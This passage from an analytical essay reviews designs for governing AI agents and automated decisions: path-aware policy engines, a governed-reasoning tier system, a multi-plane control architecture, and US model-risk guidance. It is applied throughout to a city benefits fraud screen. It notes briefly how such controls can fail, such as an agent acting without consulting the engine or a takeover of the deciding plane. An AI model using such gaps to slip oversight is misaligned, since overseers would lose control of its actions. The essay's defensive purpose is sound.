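π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is what the organisation knows about its other agents. An ordinary permission list uses only the agent and the type of action. A policy that includes the path can also limit combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the organisation.

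An agent's path may have thousands of steps, so tracking it seems to conflict with keeping the monitor small. The paper's solution is to store a short summary of the path and update it after each step. For many of the paper's example policies, it is enough to record the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far.

When several policies apply, they combine the results into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

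v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give a letter to a landlord a 10% chance of being a violation, v = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. A gate that blocks anything above 50% would block the letter, although no single policy put the chance above 10%. The formula also holds only if the policies are independent. If all ten react to the same fact, such as an address outside the city, the real probability may be close to 10%. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that policies can add up in this way, and recommend running new ones without enforcement at first to see what they would have blocked.

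The paper reports no experiments. At least two of its three authors have ties to Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. They acknowledge that its scores measure severity and do not yet match observed rates of violation. Agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step, but by the paper's definition this counts as enforcement only if an agent can't act without making the call. The paper assumes this for agents that stay within the controlled environment but does not prove it.

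When an outside company runs an agent and supplies only its logs, an organisation can only check the agent's actions afterwards. That is acceptable for actions the organisation can fully undo, such as editing a private draft, but the city shouldn't accept it for a stop that could leave rent unpaid.

### Governance as a condition of execution

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes building the governance check into the reasoning process. Most organisations apply their policies after a system produces an answer, which leaves a gap wherever someone forgot to attach a policy. In Seck's software, Cognitive Core, a case cannot finish until a governing step has assigned it to one of four tiers. Cases in the two stricter tiers wait for a person. Decisions in the two lighter tiers take effect without waiting, though in one of those tiers a person later reviews a sample.

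Seck tested the software on 11 cases about appeals to American health insurers that had refused to pay for treatment. Seck compared it with ReAct, here a single detailed prompt, and Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes a plan and then follows it. The paper's totals are slightly higher than the sum of its case-by-case results.

| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to the stated totals | 10 | 6 | 5 |
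| Correct, counted case by case | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Cases held for a person | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors that took effect without review | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Seck considers the last row the most important result, because Cognitive Core held both of its errors for review. But it held seven of the 11 cases, and seven cases picked at random would have included both errors 38% of the time. The other two systems had no way to send a case to a person, so their errors were bound to go unreviewed. Seck also chose cases that would expose the weaknesses Cognitive Core was meant to correct. The test shows that Cognitive Core can hold cases for review, but it is much too small to show that it picks the right ones.

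The governing step also relies partly on a language model. Ordinary code makes a case wait once it is in a strict tier, but a model helps decide which cases go there, so a confident mistake could end up in a light tier. For the city, a fixed rule that every stop affecting rent needs a signature would be cruder but more dependable.

### One decision, several enforcement points

Large organisations already have many enforcement points, usually under different managers. Tallam divides them into four planes: the network, the identity system that issues credentials, the machines on which software runs, and the data. Each can approve its own part of an agent's task without information about the rest. Tallam would therefore add a fifth plane, which makes one decision about each action, using the full context, and sends orders to the other four. The action does not go ahead if a plane that must respond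 beforehand cannot carry out its order.

The deciding plane can do more than allow or deny. Tallam lists six interruptions, shown here with examples from the city.

| Interruption | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the action until a question is settled | Wait while the payroll record reloads |
| Escalate | Send the decision to a person or a higher authority | Ask a caseworker |
| Narrow | Continue with fewer permissions | Let an agent read only this claimant's records |
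| Modify | Change the action before it takes effect | Withhold €50 instead of €500 |
| Defer | Continue only if a condition holds by a deadline | Stop the payment only once the claimant has replied |
| Rollback | Return to an earlier state and offset what has happened | Pay the money back and correct the letters |

Pause and defer overlap, but the list is useful because a yes-or-no gate could only stop the whole €500 or do nothing. However, the extra options make the software harder to verify. Tallam would allow interruptions at seven points in an agent's work, so there are up to 42 combinations of point and response to test, compared with two for a simple gate.

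Tallam measured only the deciding software, which took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average to make a decision with 32 rules. Tallam simulated the agent and the four other planes, and expects a real data plane to take up to several seconds for detailed classification. Tallam argues for the design's four main correctness properties but does not formally prove them, and nobody has yet shown that the whole design works in a real organisation.

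### Separate or built in

The main argument for a separate control is that it keeps working when the system it governs is wrong. The city can also change its rent rule in an afternoon without waiting for the supplier's next release, and an auditor can read one set of rules instead of searching through several applications.

The first argument for building controls into an application is that the application has more context than an outside gate. The screen's application may have data showing that half the payroll records arrived late, while the gate receives only a request to stop a payment. Similarly, Tallam acknowledges that the best time to catch an agent's harmful plan is when the agent forms it, but few agent programs let outside software intervene then. Nearly all allow it when the agent is about to use a tool.

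Speed is a weaker argument, at least for a benefit office. If checking each of the city's 3,360 stops a year took 9.61 milliseconds, the total delay would be 32 seconds a year. Speed matters more for a trading firm. Knight Capital made about 89,000 trades a minute during its 45-minute failure in 2012, while one copy of Fatmi's software handled 7,800 actions a minute. A firm trading at that rate would need a dozen copies or a much simpler check, such as a cap on its total exposure.

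A separate control can also become a single point of failure. Kaptein and colleagues hold that where the law requires the control, the only acceptable default is failing closed, which means blocking the action when the control breaks down. Whether that is safe depends on what the gate controls. If it controls decisions to stop payments, a one-day breakdown lets through about 13 payments that the screen would have stopped, seven or eight of them to honest claimants. If it controlled all payments, no one would be paid during the same breakdown. The city should therefore put the gate on decisions to stop payments.

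Requiring several components to agree makes breakdowns more frequent. A component that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If an action needs five such components and they fail independently, it is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. The city could tolerate that for payment stops, but a hospital probably couldn't for drug orders.

The most serious objection to a shared service is that it concentrates power over policy. Whoever edits its rules can change how every department treats every claimant, perhaps with a single line. Tallam calls a takeover of the deciding plane "catastrophic" and relies on repeatable decisions to reveal one, because an auditor who reran past requests would get different answers. But a rerun wouldn't reveal a harsh rule that an authorised official had entered properly, because the answers would match. The city would need other protections,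 such as publishing each rule change and requiring a second official from outside the department to sign it.

For these reasons, judgements that need a lot of context belong in the application, and simple limits on serious actions belong in a gate that the city controls. A shared service is worth its risks only for limits that span several systems, such as a cap on what all departments together may take from one household.

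### Effective challenge in American banks

A second signature protects claimants only if the person who gives it understands the rule and can refuse. American bank regulators call this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk, SR 11-7, made it a guiding principle and describes it as critical analysis by objective, informed people. Ofqual's advisory group could not challenge the purpose of the exam model in this way.

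On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that letter with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle but changes much of the surrounding guidance. The table's older description of harm comes from the version of the 2011 guidance on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) website (2024).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
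|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge requires | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and organisational standing |
| Typical wording | Banks "should manage model risk" | "Sound practice involves assessing model risk" |
| Harm from models | "Adverse consequences (including financial loss)" | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Banks concerned | Banks in general, with simpler methods where models matter less | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

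The narrower description of harm matters to customers. A credit model that wrongly refuses thousands of reliable borrowers may cost a bank very little, so its model risk could be low under the new definition.

The analyst who noticed the problem with double pay has the expertise but no standing to change anything, and is not independent because they report to the head of benefits, who wants the savings. The city auditor has independence and standing but may not understand the model. If the analyst reported to the auditor, and the screen's authority expired every 90 days unless the auditor renewed it, together they would meet the three requirements of expertise, independence and standing.

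SR 26-2 states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on a bank's organisational structure. This lets a small bank have a capable colleague from another team review a model. It could also give a large bank an excuse to have the people who check models report to the person who builds them, although the guidance warns about conflicting incentives between the two groups.

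SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. A bank could therefore go without effective challenge and face no criticism from its supervisor until the consequences became unsafe or illegal. Judged by the four conditions, the guidance describes a good control but gives regulators little authority to require it.

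There is a case for this restraint. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another of the three agencies, argues in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that practices which suit one bank may be ineffective at another. In 2025, it had already told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. Uniform rules can also lead banks to produce paperwork about trivial models, as Michael Power's account of auditing would predict. But the agencies could have allowed for differences between banks and still required effective challenge for the models that matter most.

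The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Banks should use their general risk management to decide on controls for anything the guidance excludes. This leaves bankers to work out many questions about agents themselves, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out.

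The exclusion is partly defensible, because banks validate a model by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and this is harder when an agent may take a different route each time it does the same task. But effective challenge doesn't depend on the type of software, and an agent that can move money needs expert critics with the power to stop it at least as much as a credit score does. The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

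### Providers, deployers and regulators

When an outside company supplies the model, no single organisation has both the knowledge and the power to correct it. The provider can change the model for all its customers but doesn't see which claimants wrongly lost money, while the deployer sees the results but often can't inspect the model.

The EU AI Act broadly follows this division. Providers must build in logging and human oversight measures, monitor performance and correct faulty systems. Article 9, as Kaptein and colleagues describe it, also requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's lifetime. Deployers must assign competent reviewers and suspend a system that may present a risk. Each side needs the other's help to meet these duties, so the contract has to cover how they share outcomes, logs and warnings.

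In SR 26-2, the American agencies leave more of the work with the user. They recognise that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but they still consider it sound practice to have someone validate the product and to monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for the bank's purpose. The city could run the same checks using its own settled claims.

A deployer can also control which version of a model it uses. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the policy engine stores a hash of each agent's approved definition and blocks a task from starting if the current definition differs. It also blocks agents with no documented purpose, risk class or owner. A similar check at the city's gate would allow a system to stop payments only if it matched its register entry. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, though, the city may have to trust the version number the supplier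 reports.

Regulators can't examine 13 payment stops a day in every city, and they tend to intervene late. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 for practices that had begun in 2018. But regulators are independent and have legal powers that nobody inside the organisation may possess. They can use these powers earlier by approving criteria in advance, as the FDA does for changes to medical devices. A regulator could also require automatic notice whenever an organisation loosens a limit or ignores an alarm, so it wouldn't have to wait for complaints.

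### Placing the city's controls

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a "governance control plane" with seven functions. Four institutional layers carry out these functions during a system's design, use and review. A city with one fraud screen can manage with a simpler plan.

| Function | Location | Owner | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trace | The screen and the gate write it, and the city stores it | Records office | Payment resumes if the office misses the deadline for producing a trace |
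| Explanation | The application drafts it from the trace | Benefits department | The gate rejects a stop with no written reason |
| Human review | Before the gate | Caseworkers | Any caseworker can refuse a stop |
| Autonomy limits | The gate | Head of benefits, with the city auditor's signature for any loosening | The gate blocks stops outside the limits |
| Approval of model versions | The gate | Analyst, who reports to the auditor | The gate rejects flags from unapproved versions |
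| Cap on deductions from a household | Shared control service | Joint board of the departments | The service blocks deductions above the cap |
| Drift monitoring | Outside the screen, using investigated claims | Analyst | Two days after an alarm, the gate requires a second caseworker's signature |
| Model rollback | The supplier's servers | Supplier, on the city's order | Head of benefits can switch to manual checks immediately |
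| Repair of decisions | Appeals office | Appeal officers | They can restore a payment without the supplier's agreement |
| Outside supervision | Regulator and courts | The regulator and the judges | Whatever orders the law allows, usually after the harm |

In the March claim, the screen would still produce a score of 0.83 and trigger a request to stop the payment. Without a signature, the gate would let the payment continue. A caseworker would then check the payroll record and refuse the request, and if the caseworker signed by mistake, the claimant could still appeal.

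The plan relies heavily on the city auditor, who must approve looser limits and supervises the analyst responsible for model versions and drift. If the city left the post vacant to save money, several controls would weaken at once. The gate should therefore keep its existing limits until an auditor has signed off on looser ones, even if a vacancy delays the change.
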